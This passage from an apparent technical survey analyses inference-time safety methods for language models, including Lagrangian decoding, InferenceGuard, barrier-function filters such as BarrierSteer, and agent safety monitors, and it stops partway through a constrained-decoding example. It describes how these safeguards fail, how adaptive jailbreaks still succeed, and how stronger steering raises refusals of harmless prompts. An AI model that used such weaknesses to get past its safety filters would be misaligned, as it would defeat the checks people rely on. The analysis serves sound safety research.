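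Chittepu and colleagues interpret the limit as a bound on expected cost only for methods that sample whole replies, such as best-of-N, and call token-level use a heuristic. They add that LARA makes no approximations beyond those token-level decoders already make. However, the multiplier no longer ensures that the limit holds at the token level.

### Best-of-N is not the tilted distribution

Best-of-N samples whole replies, but not from $\pi_\lambda$. It reweights each reply by $Nu^{N-1}$, which depends only on $u$, the share of the reference distribution that scores lower, while tilting reweights by an exponential of the score itself. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* compares these two factors to determine when the distributions coincide. The factors must be equal for almost every reply, which requires the scaled score to be $(N-1)\log u$ plus a constant, and nothing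 ensures that a learned score takes that form.

The mismatch can make harmful replies less or more frequent. In the running example, a multiplier of 3.06 ranks B above A and both above the harmful replies, so best-of-20 is harmful only if all 20 draws are, which practically never happens. Suppose instead that a prompt has a safe reply with reward 0 and probability 0.99, and a harmful reply with reward 5 and probability 0.01. A limit of 0.05 gives a multiplier of 3.35, and the tilted distribution is harmful exactly 5% of the time. But the harmful reply has the higher combined score, 1.65, so best-of-20 returns it whenever it is among the draws, which happens 18% of the time. Best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time.

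Chittepu and colleagues advise making $N$ at least as large as the number of replies per calibration prompt, since a smaller $N$ would make the multiplier too aggressive. In this example, however, a larger $N$ makes the violation worse. They also don't report a value for $\beta$, which the multiplier depends on but best-of-N doesn't have.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) confirms that for a fixed number of draws, no general guarantee can make best-of-N approximate the tilted distribution. In its own three-reply example, the two stay apart until $n$ is about 50. It proposes drawing $n$ replies and choosing among them at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. The resulting distribution $\pi_n$ satisfies

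$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_n)\le\log\!\left(1+\frac{v}{n}\right),$$

where $v$ is the variance of $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ under the reference model, divided by its squared mean. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the paper proves that no faster rate holds in general.

This sampler suits LARA's multiplier much better. With 20 draws, it gives the harmful reply 4.2% of the time on the two-reply prompt. On the running example, it gives a harmful reply about 5.3% of the time, which is slightly over the limit, so an operator would still need a small margin.

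### What the average leaves open for a single prompt

LARA's limit applies to all prompts together, not to each prompt separately. Suppose 99% of prompts are like the running example and the other 1% are like the second prompt from the discussion of weights. The reference model is unsafe 90% of the time on that second prompt. The search gives a multiplier of 3.18, and exactly 5% of all replies are harmful. The rate of harmful replies is 4.4% on the common prompts and 60% on the rare ones.

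Keeping the rare prompts within the 5% limit would require a multiplier of 6.52. Using that multiplier for every prompt would lower average reward on the common prompts from 0.68 to 0.62. An operator might accept that loss, but would first have to notice that the rare prompts exceed the limit, which the overall average hides. SITAlign's separate multipliers could in principle handle the rare prompts if it calculated them accurately.

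Negative costs, like those in LARA's experiments, allow even larger differences between prompts, through the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues describe. The calibration also does not cover a change in who is asking. A user who sends only the rare prompt gets a harmful reply 60% of the time, even with the same multiplier and limit.

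## Does decoding described as almost surely safe keep every reply within its limit?

LARA allows a harmful reply 60% of the time on the rare prompts because its limit applies to an average. Applying the limit to each reply separately is the obvious remedy, and Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) designed a decoder called InferenceGuard to do this. In the February 2025 abstract of *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, they make a very strong claim for open-ended text, that the approach "ensures LLMs generate safe responses almost surely".

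The theorem behind the "almost surely safe" claim is essentially sound, but it applies to an ideal decoder that nobody can run. The program that Ji and colleagues tested exceeded its limit on about 9% of replies with one model and on none with another.

### Tracking the remaining budget

InferenceGuard treats writing as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under a limit. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the only effect of an action is to append that token. There are two costs. The task cost is the reward with its sign reversed, and the decoder pays it once, when the reply ends. The safety cost can arise at any step, so harm can show up before the reply is finished. The problem is

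$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC_{\text{task}}(x,y_{\le t})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t\gamma^tC_{\text{safety}}(x,y_{\le t})\le d\;\;\text{almost surely}.$$

The number $d$ is the safety budget. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later harm count slightly less. Ji and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so harm at the 128th token counts about 12% less than harm at the start.

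They give two reasons for not using a Lagrange multiplier: the standard algorithms need gradients from the language model, and the multiplier needs tuning. LARA avoids the first problem by finding its multiplier before deployment. But a fixed multiplier penalizes each unit of harm equally, whether the reply has been harmless so far or has almost reached its limit.

Instead, Ji and colleagues adapt the method of Sauté RL and add the remaining budget $z$ to the state:

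$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-C_{\text{safety}}(x,y_{\le t})}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, this is plain subtraction. Suppose that the budget is 10 and the first three blocks of text cost 3, 4 and 2, which leaves 1. Another block costing 2 would take the budget to −1, while one costing 0.5 would leave 0.5. The method then replaces the task cost with

$$\tilde C(x,y_{\le t},z_t)=\begin{cases}C_{\text{task}}(x,y_{\le t}) & z_t>0\\ +\infty & z_t\le 0.\end{cases}$$

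The block with a cost of 2 therefore leads to an infinite penalty, and the block with a cost of 0.5 leads to none. At the start of the reply, with 10 units left, the block with a cost of 2 would also have led to no penalty.

The decoder is therefore not rewarded for leaving any of the budget unused. Ji and colleagues report that InferenceGuard's highest total costs were just below the budget, as they expected. Operators should therefore choose a budget they would accept even if many replies used nearly all of it.

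In the four-reply example, a budget of 0.5 rules out the harmful replies C and D, which each have a cost of 1. B is the more helpful of the remaining two, so an exact solution would always produce B. The same is true for the second prompt from the discussion of weights, where the reference model gives a harmful reply 90% of the time.

The method assumes that safety costs are never negative, so the budget never grows and a reply that exceeds it cannot recover. With negative costs, harmless text could raise the budget, so safety compensation could also occur within a single reply. In the example with 1 unit left, a block with a cost of −6 would raise the budget to 7, and the next block could then have a cost of 6, more than any block before it.

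### What Theorems 1 and 2 prove

InferenceGuard evaluates partial replies using the language model's internal state instead of their text. Let $\phi$ map a text to this state, which consists of the numbers the model has stored for the earlier tokens, together with its current output. Theorem 1 makes the following assumptions.

- The latent state preserves costs and transitions. Two partial replies with the same latent state and the same remaining budget must have the same cost for every next token and lead to the same latent states.
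- With a finite penalty $n$ in place of infinity, the cost is bounded, measurable and non-negative. For each token it is also lower semicontinuous in the latent state and the budget, which means that wherever the cost jumps, it takes the lower value.
- Transitions are weakly continuous, so a small change in the latent state causes only a small change in the distribution of the next one.

The first assumption is plausible for the full internal state, which keeps some trace of every earlier token. The second fails for the penalty as printed, because the cost jumps at $z=0$ and takes the higher value there. Allowing $z=0$ would fix this and make the penalty match the constraint, which permits a reply to use exactly its budget. In any case, a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many replies, so a best one exists without any continuity assumption.

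Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 has three conclusions, though none of them limits harm yet. For every finite $n$, an optimal policy exists and satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the lowest achievable cost from a state is the cost of the best next token plus the discounted lowest achievable cost from the state that follows. As $n$ grows, these optimal values rise towards those of the problem with an infinite penalty. A policy that is optimal in the latent space is also optimal for the text, although the proof compares it only with policies that act through $\phi$.

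By Theorem 2, if a policy $\pi^*$ solves the problem with the infinite penalty exactly and has finite expected cost, then it stays within the budget almost surely and is optimal among the policies that do. If $\pi^*$ had any positive probability of exceeding the budget, its expected cost would be infinite, which contradicts the assumption that it is finite.

The safety half of this argument doesn't require $\pi^*$ to be optimal, since any policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget for the same reason. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption of a finite cost, which requires at least one possible reply to the prompt to stay within the budget, as a short refusal usually would. In reinforcement learning, it can be harder to establish that staying within the budget is possible, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) credits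 Castellano and colleagues with working out the smallest workable budget for one class of problems.

Ji and colleagues use "almost surely" and "with a probability approaching one" interchangeably. Theorem 2 gives a probability of exactly one. A probability that only approaches one might be well below it for any amount of computation an operator can practically use.

Appending a token is deterministic, so an optimal policy $\pi^*$ can always return the reply with the lowest task cost among those within the budget. Finding that reply exactly would require searching every possible string, which is infeasible. The reply might also be unusable, because the objective has no KL penalty to keep $\pi^*$ close to the reference model.

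Ji and colleagues have since narrowed the claim. A later abstract limits the formal guarantee to "the given cost model", which makes clear that the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses. The difference between the exact optimum and what the program produces is a separate problem. The peer-reviewed version appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026).

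### What InferenceGuard runs

The remaining budget doesn't show whether a reply can still finish within its limit. If 1 unit is left and every sensible way to finish the sentence uses 2, the reply is bound to exceed its limit but has no penalty yet. Ji and colleagues tried adding the budget to two methods that steer one token at a time, ARGS and RE-Control, which adjusts the model's internal state. They found this ineffective because the budget has no influence until it runs out, and by then these methods can't recover.

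InferenceGuard therefore looks ahead using a critic, a separate network of about 0.7 billion parameters with two output heads. One head estimates the probability that some budget will be left when the reply ends, and the other estimates the final task cost. Ji and colleagues trained both on replies from the unsteered model, five for each training prompt. The critic thus predicts how the unsteered model would finish a reply, as the value function in Controlled Decoding does, whereas the Bellman equation requires the best possible ending.

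The search then works as follows.

1. Draw $N$ continuations of 32 tokens each from the partial replies kept so far. In the main experiments, $N$ is 128.
2. Score each one. If the critic puts the probability of staying within budget at 0.5 or less, the score is a fixed penalty $n$. Otherwise it is the predicted task cost. For a finished reply, the program checks the actual budget and task cost. If the cost model can judge unfinished text, the program can also penalise a partial reply that has already overspent.
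3. If no continuation is acceptable, try again, this time suppressing the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed attempts. After the second round, accept the continuations whatever their scores.
4. Keep the best quarter and repeat, up to 128 tokens. Return the reply with the best score.

The finite penalty matters less than the other differences from the theorem. If task costs are bounded, replies have a maximum length, and some reply fits the budget, an exact optimiser makes the same choice with a large enough $n$ as with an infinite penalty. In the search, $n$ only has to be worse than every task cost to rank overspending replies last.

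The cut-off of 0.5 matters more. Continuations with a 49% and a 1% risk of exceeding the limit both pass, and the predicted task cost then decides between them. In the running example, the unsteered model writes a harmful reply 40% of the time after "Sure", so even a perfect critic would let that opening through. On the second prompt, the figure is about 95%, so the critic would penalise "Sure" and push the search towards the refusal A, although the safe and more useful reply B was still possible.

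A limited search can also miss every acceptable continuation. If 1% of continuations would stay within budget, 128 independent draws miss all of them 28% of the time, and two rounds of 128 miss them about 8% of the time. These figures ignore the suppressed tokens, which could make the second round better or worse. More draws reduce the risk, which may be what "approaching one" refers to. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that choosing well among samples doesn't determine how many samples the search needs, and they prove no rate.

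The program returns a reply even if every candidate is over budget. It can compute the final total before it sends anything, so it could return a fixed refusal instead. If the cost model put that refusal within the budget, every reply would satisfy the limit according to the cost model, even without an exact optimum. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers procedures that can abstain in this way, but it mainly studies replies that a refusal rule can't catch because they pass the learned safety score and still break the true constraint.

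Reinforcement learning offers a stricter alternative to penalties. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* describes a shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which restricts the actions an agent can take. The shield guarantees a limit on the probability of reaching unsafe states and preserves the constrained optimum, provided that the safety dynamics are known. For text, the effect of adding a token is known exactly, but a decoder lacks a practical way to work out which partial replies can still end within the budget.

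### The test on PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard with a budget of 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts for safety tests. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca-7B and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Alpaca-7B had no safety training. They compared InferenceGuard with other decoding methods that used either a Lagrange multiplier of 5 or the same budget state.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: reward |
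|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| ARGS, multiplier | 75.8% | 3.21 | 81% | 2.26 |
| Best-of-200, multiplier | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Beam search, multiplier | 50.19% | 6.58 | 87.35% | 8.63 |
| Best-of-200, budget state | 60.07% | 7.51 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, budget state | 58.89% | 8.29 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
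| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

Beam search here is the same kind of blockwise search with $N=128$. InferenceGuard kept the most replies within budget on both models. This reduced reward very little on Beaver, but on Alpaca, beam search with the budget state had a clearly higher reward. With the critic, InferenceGuard took 71 seconds per reply on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver, compared with just over one second for the unsteered models.

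The results also show that a lower average cost does not necessarily mean more replies stay within budget. On Alpaca, best-of-500 had an average cost of −1.27 with a multiplier and 0.42 with the budget state, but the multiplier kept only 52.17% of replies within budget, compared with 65.74% for the budget state. A multiplier keeps rewarding lower costs in replies that are already safe, which does not make the other replies safer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to multipliers, though, because Ji and colleagues mostly fixed theirs at 5 instead of calibrating it to the limit. Raising it to 10 for best-of-500 increased the share within budget only to 54.01%.

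Most of InferenceGuard's lead on Alpaca seems to come from its second round with suppressed tokens, which the theorems don't cover. Beam search with the budget state kept 58.89% of replies within budget. InferenceGuard without the critic reached 88.14% with the same number of candidates, and the second round is the main difference between the two methods. Adding the critic raised the result by another 2.9 percentage points. Ji and colleagues attribute beam search's worse results to its failure to account for its previous mistakes.

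Suppressing tokens may also explain some of the awkward English in the sample replies. When asked how to cause economic panic with a cyberattack, Alpaca with InferenceGuard and the critic refused on the grounds that "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

### How to read 91% and 100%

With Alpaca, about 9% of replies exceeded the limit. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which applies only to a policy whose expected cost is finite under the infinite penalty. Because some replies exceeded the limit, the decoding method has an infinite expected cost, and under the theorem's objective it is no better than the unsteered model, whose expected cost is also infinite. The increase from 29% to 91% of replies within the limit is useful, but it is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

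The most likely cause of the failures is the limited search. Best-of-500 with the budget state still went over budget on 34% of the prompts. If it returned a reply within budget whenever it sampled one, then all 500 of Alpaca's replies went over budget for about a third of the prompts. Safe replies to those prompts existed, since a refusal is always possible, but Alpaca was very unlikely to write one.

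The assumption of non-negative costs also looks doubtful. Alpaca with InferenceGuard and the critic had an average cost of −1.01, and Beaver had an average of −2.94. Unless the program set negative scores to zero before adding them up, harmless text could increase the remaining budget.

The 100% result for Beaver doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If a decoder had no failures on 3,400 independent prompts, the number of test samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 0.09%, or one reply in 1,100. The actual test probably used a different number of prompts, because several of the reported percentages don't match a whole number of replies out of 3,400. With 1,000 prompts, the upper limit would be 0.3%. Beaver was also the easier case, since three quarters of its replies were within budget before steering.

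A reply can also be within budget and still be harmful, even if the cost model that steered the search and counted the failures made no errors. Ji and colleagues took that model from Safe RLHF, where a positive cost means "harmful". A reply with a total cost of 9 must therefore contain something that the cost model scores as harmful, yet it counts as safe in this test.

The test also did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Theorem 2 applies regardless of where a prompt comes from, so an exact optimum would stay within budget on a jailbreak too, as measured by the cost model. The program has no such protection, because an attacker can look for prompts on which acceptable continuations are too rare for the search to find or on which the critic is wrong. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, including the analysis of whether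 their guarantees hold there.

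## What do safety filters borrowed from control theory guarantee?

InferenceGuard's penalty doesn't change until the budget runs out, and by then it may be too late to fix the reply. Engineers who keep cars and robots away from obstacles have the same problem, and they often solve it with a filter that limits how quickly a machine may approach danger. Researchers have applied such filters to language models since 2024. The strictest version guarantees a classifier's score for every output, as long as at least one token is permitted at every step. Versions that act on a model's internal state don't guarantee anything about the text.

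### Control barrier functions

Let $x_k$ be the state of a machine at step $k$, and let $b$ be a function that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

$$b(x_{k+1})\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,b(x_k),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

If the machine starts in the safe set and every step satisfies this condition, then $b(x_k)\ge(1-\alpha)^k\,b(x_0)\ge0$, so the machine never leaves the set. The continuous-time version requires $b$ to change at a rate of at least $-\alpha b$. The function $b$ is a control barrier function if there is always an available action that satisfies the condition.

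Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall, $b$ is the distance to the wall in metres, and $\alpha=0.2$. The car may then cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance in each step. The driver wants to move 1.5 metres per step.

| Step | Distance to wall | Largest permitted move | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 8.50 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 5.60 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
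| 5 | 4.48 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The filter leaves the first two moves unchanged and then shortens each one after that, so the car keeps getting closer to the wall without touching it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) explains that such a filter changes the requested action only as much as needed to keep the state safe.

This example assumes the car can shorten its next move at will. A real car keeps rolling, so distance alone isn't a control barrier function for it. The function would also have to include speed, to leave room for braking.

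### Filtering tokens

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The barrier function is a classifier's score, positive for desirable text and negative for undesirable. At each step, the filter removes every token that would break the barrier condition and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the text currently scores 0.8, then $\alpha=0.3$ permits tokens that leave a score of at least 0.56. Setting $\alpha=1$ permits any token that leaves a score of at least zero, so the filter acts as an ordinary blacklist.

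In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), Miyaoka and Inoue prove that their filter intervenes as little as possible at each step. Of all next-token distributions that satisfy the condition with probability one, the filtered distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the original.

To apply the filter to the four-reply example, let the score be the reference model's chance of finishing safely minus its chance of finishing harmfully. The score is 0.6 before the first word, 1 after "Sorry" and 0.2 after "Sure". The finished reply B scores 1, and the harmful replies C and D score −1.

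With $\alpha=0.8$, the first word must leave a score of at least 0.12, so "Sure" is allowed. The filter then blocks C and D, and the decoder gives A and B half the time each. With $\alpha=0.3$, the first word must leave at least 0.42, so the filter blocks "Sure" and the decoder always refuses. Both settings prevent harm, but the stricter one also loses the useful safe answer. The theorem covers only one token at a time, and the milder setting doesn't make the smallest possible change to the distribution over complete replies. That change would remove C and D and rescale, giving A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%.

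Because CBF-LLM removes tokens instead of penalising them, it can enforce a hard constraint on the classifier's score. This constraint guarantees that the score stays at or above zero only if the starting text already scores at least zero. CBF-LLM scores the prompt and the reply together, so a harmful request could put the starting text outside the safe set. From a score of −0.5 with $\alpha=0.3$, the condition permits −0.35 after the next token, then −0.245, and never requires the score to reach zero.

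The guarantee also requires at least one permitted token at every step, and nothing ensures this when a learned classifier decides which tokens are permitted. The published procedure checks tokens in order of probability until it finds a set number of permitted ones, but it has no rule for what to do if it reaches the end of the vocabulary first. *RBCBF* combines barrier control with rollback, which lets a decoder return to an earlier point in the reply.

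Miyaoka and Inoue assume an accurate classifier but acknowledge that a perfect one is hard to build. Their classifier was trained on complete texts, so it may misjudge unfinished ones. For example, the filter could block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" after the first few words. If users see only the finished reply, such errors mainly reduce usefulness, because the guarantee depends on the classifier's score for that finished reply. A look-ahead version avoids these premature blocks by checking the condition only at the end of each block of several tokens.

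Miyaoka and Inoue report that the barrier condition steered Llama 3 towards positive sentiment with fewer interventions, but their experiments don't show how well the filter prevents harm.

### BarrierSteer

CBF-LLM is slow because it has to run a classifier on each candidate token. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) designed BarrierSteer to avoid this by working on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. The model then turns the last layer's hidden states into logits.

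Tran and colleagues start with replies that a classifier has labelled safe or unsafe, and record the hidden state at layer 20 for each token. Every token gets the label of its whole reply, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful reply count as unsafe. In the main experiments, 320 harmful behaviours produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model. They then train four small networks, the barriers $b_1,\dots,b_4$, so that all four scores are non-negative for safe states and at least one is negative for unsafe states.

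During generation, let $h_t$ be the hidden state for token $t$, and let $v=h_t-h_{t-1}$ be its change since the previous token. If any barrier score is negative, BarrierSteer looks for the change $u$ closest to $v$ that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\min_u\;\|u-v\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla b_k(h_t)^{\top}u+\alpha\,b_k(h_t)\ge0\;\;\text{for every }k.$$

BarrierSteer then replaces $h_t$ with $h_{t-1}+u$. Finding $u$ is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The gradient $\nabla b_k$ is the direction in which the barrier score rises fastest, so the constraint makes a negative score rise at a rate proportional to how negative it is. Because BarrierSteer acts only outside the safe set, a larger $\alpha$ makes its steering stronger, whereas in CBF-LLM a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter milder.

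Solving the program directly takes about 34 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2-1.5B. To make this faster, Tran and colleagues merge the barriers into one with the log-sum-exp function:

$$B(h)=-\frac1\kappa\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\big(-\kappa\,b_k(h)\big).$$

The merged score is never higher than the lowest barrier score, so $B\ge0$ implies that every constraint holds. It is also at most $(\log K)/\kappa$ below the lowest score. For barrier scores of 0.5 and 2, for example, it is 0.30 with $\kappa=1$ and almost exactly 0.50 with $\kappa=10$. With only one constraint, the program has a direct solution:

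$$u^{*}=v+\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{-\alpha B-\nabla B^{\top}v}{\|\nabla B\|^2}\right)\nabla B.$$

This takes 2.4 milliseconds. SaP, an earlier method that learns linear boundaries and moves hidden states by gradient descent, takes 191.

BarrierSteer's theorem holds if the barriers are smooth and the change $v$ accurately describes the local movement of the hidden state. Under these assumptions, a state inside the merged safe set stays inside, and the violation of a state outside it shrinks by a factor of at least $e^{\alpha}$ per step. At the default $\alpha=0.01$, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per step, so halving a violation could take about 69 steps.

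The proof also treats the correction as a movement from $h_t$, while the program applies it from $h_{t-1}$. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that equals its barrier score. If the state goes from −2 to −1, the program's constraint already holds, so the state stays at −1 and the correction doesn't reduce the violation. If the state goes from −1 to −1.5, the program moves it to −0.985, which is still unsafe. Tran and colleagues state that one correction need not bring the state into the safe set.

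### How well BarrierSteer works

Tran and colleagues tested the method on 80 held-out harmful behaviours with nine standard attacks, and separately with an adaptive attack optimised against the defended model. The table shows percentages without and with BarrierSteer. Attack success is the share of attempts that produce a harmful reply, and GSM8K is a mathematics benchmark.

| Model | Standard attack success | Adaptive attack success | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
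|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer greatly reduced the success rate of standard attacks, and had the lowest rate of all the tested defences on each model. But its barriers were trained on replies to the same nine attacks, and the same classifier labelled the training replies and judged the test replies. On Gemma, no standard attack succeeded in any of five runs, yet the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs.

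Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer preserves utility. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU barely changed, but Qwen's mathematics accuracy fell by almost half. SaP and two simpler steering methods caused similar drops on Qwen.

On Qwen, strengthening the steering by raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 reduced adaptive attack success from 24.8% to 2.7%. But it also raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 29% to 77% and lowered its MMLU score from 55.7 to 37.8.

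This matters for the paper's best result on merging barriers. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and tested them on Qwen, which gave harmful replies 22.8% of the time without steering. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and the merged barrier to 0.86%. The experiment used $\alpha=1$, and its results tables list only harmful replies, not refusals or accuracy.

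It also used $\kappa=0.01$. With 14 barriers, the merged score can be non-negative only if the barrier scores average at least $(\log14)/0.01\approx264$. The training loss doesn't push scores that high, because a safe state incurs no loss once its scores reach zero. The merged safe set may therefore be almost empty, which would make each correction very large. With $\kappa=50$, where the merged score is close to the lowest barrier score, 7.6% of replies were harmful. Tran and colleagues attribute the advantage of a small $\kappa$ to the wider range of categories it takes into account. That may be part of the reason, but their theorem covers both values and doesn't explain the difference.

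### The gap between hidden states and text

Tran and colleagues say in an appendix that BarrierSteer does not provide a worst-case safety guarantee. One reason is that safety data are finite, while the number of possible generations and hidden states is enormous. The barriers can misclassify states unlike those in the training data, so a state with a non-negative score may be unsafe.

The other reason is that the barriers constrain hidden states rather than text. After the correction at layer 20, later layers process the state further and the decoder chooses a token, so a state that satisfies the barriers can still lead to unsafe text. Better barriers would reduce this problem. To guarantee safe text, though, a theorem that hidden states stay within a region would also need a proof that every text the decoder can produce from that region is safe.

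With ordinary sampling, steering leaves every harmful reply possible, as a finite tilt does. BarrierSteer therefore can't satisfy an almost-sure constraint on the text, even if every hidden state stays in the safe set. Its tests used greedy decoding, which avoids this problem but can still choose a harmful token.

### A proven margin for an idealised model

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025) proves a stronger theorem by simplifying the model. It treats a language model as a system that evolves continuously, and it controls only the first token. According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), the main result is that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier defines a control barrier function for almost every choice of the simplified model's weights.

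An ordinary barrier function lets the state come arbitrarily close to the boundary, as the car does with the wall. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, added a minimum distance. Let $b$ be a toxicity threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token, and let $\varepsilon$ be the required margin. Their filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the state approaches the margin, such as

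$$V(b)=\log\frac{b}{b-\varepsilon},\qquad b>\varepsilon.$$

The filter makes $V$ fall towards its value at a target level $b_c>\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le-\beta\,\big(V(b)-V(b_c)\big).$$

$\beta$ sets the speed of recovery. The paper's simulation uses $\varepsilon=0.1$, $b_c=0.3$ and $\beta=2$. At $b=0.2$, the condition makes $b$ rise at a rate of at least 0.115 per unit of time, while at $b=0.4$ it lets $b$ fall at a rate of up to 0.28. Singh and colleagues prove that $b$ never drops below the lower of its starting value and $b_c$, so it stays above the margin.

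The theorem holds only while the state remains in a region where the following conditions are met.

- The toxicity score is twice continuously differentiable and never flat.
- The first token has enough influence on the last one.
- The filter can apply corrections of any size at every instant.

The starting state must also be above the margin and not approaching it too fast. Even if the condition on the first token's influence holds at each state for almost every choice of weights, it may fail somewhere in the region, because the exceptional weights can differ from one state to the next. Applying the theorem to a trained model therefore requires checking the condition for that model's weights throughout the region.

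The idealised model treats the depth of the network as continuous time and leaves out separate layers, causal masking and sampling. Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated transformer with two tokens. In 150 runs, the filter's median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier filter, but it used 56 times as much control effort. Although no run crossed the threshold, 1.3% breached the margin, probably because the program updates its correction at intervals rather than continuously. Singh and colleagues conclude that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models".

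### Filters for agents

For an AI system that acts in the world, stopping can itself be dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that refuses to act while steering a car towards an obstacle. The paper's predictive filter has a monitor that evaluates each proposed action, a fallback policy that suggests safer ones, and a rule that switches to the fallback if the monitor predicts danger.

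The filter defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from failure in state $s$, with negative values for failures. The safety value is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it:

$$V(s_0)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\ell(s_t).$$

If $V$ is negative, failure is already unavoidable. Using $V$ addresses the braking problem in the car example because the monitor can intervene while recovery is still possible.

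Pandya and colleagues estimate $V$ by reinforcement learning in a simulator, without bounding the error. Their equation for $V$ also averages over random outcomes. An action with a 90% chance of a future value of 1 and a 10% chance of −1 has an average of 0.8, so a monitor that computed $V$ exactly could still approve it, even though it leads to failure 10% of the time.

ReGuard is a safety filter trained from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In simulated driving, its fallback policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the simulator's true state failed in 13.2%, which suggests some starting positions were very hard. ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the proposed actions from which its own fallback failed to recover.

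The monitor and the fallback policy have to suit each other. Pandya and colleagues paired a good fallback policy with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure. The success rate barely improved because the warnings came too late for the fallback to help.

In a shopping test, ReGuard kept the total under $50 from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without extra training. When ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, it intervened at 62% of steps, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who responded only to urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers put the correct action in ReGuard's prompt for both driver tests, so the results show only how well it could persuade a driver.

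ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to failure. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many settings where agents work have no such simulator.

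## Which properties can decoding enforce in every output?

CBF-LLM's filter is only as reliable as its learned classifier, and it can leave the decoder with no permitted token. Constrained decoding replaces the classifier with a program that decides exactly whether a text has some property, such as being valid JSON. It can then enforce that property in every output, whatever the prompt. But this only works for properties defined precisely enough for a program to check, and no one has defined "harmful" that precisely.

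### From a rule to a mask

A finite automaton checks text by moving between a finite number of states. It begins in a starting state, moves to the next state with each token, and accepts the text if it finishes in one of its accepting states. A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to unlimited depth, so a format that allows this, such as JSON, needs a context-free grammar, which is a set of replacement rules. With a grammar, a parser keeps track of the state.

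At each step, the decoder does the following.

1. Find the automaton's state for the text so far.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, look up the next state and check whether any path leads from there to an accepting state.
3. Set the probability of every token that fails this check to zero, rescale the rest and sample.

The decoder permits the stop token only in an accepting state.

Suppose a model uses a computer by writing tool calls such as `run(ls)`, and the operator wants to forbid the command `rm`, which deletes files. The model's vocabulary is `run(`, `r`, `m`, `rm`, `ls`, `)` and a stop token.

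| State | Text so far | Permitted tokens and next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | `run(` → 1 |
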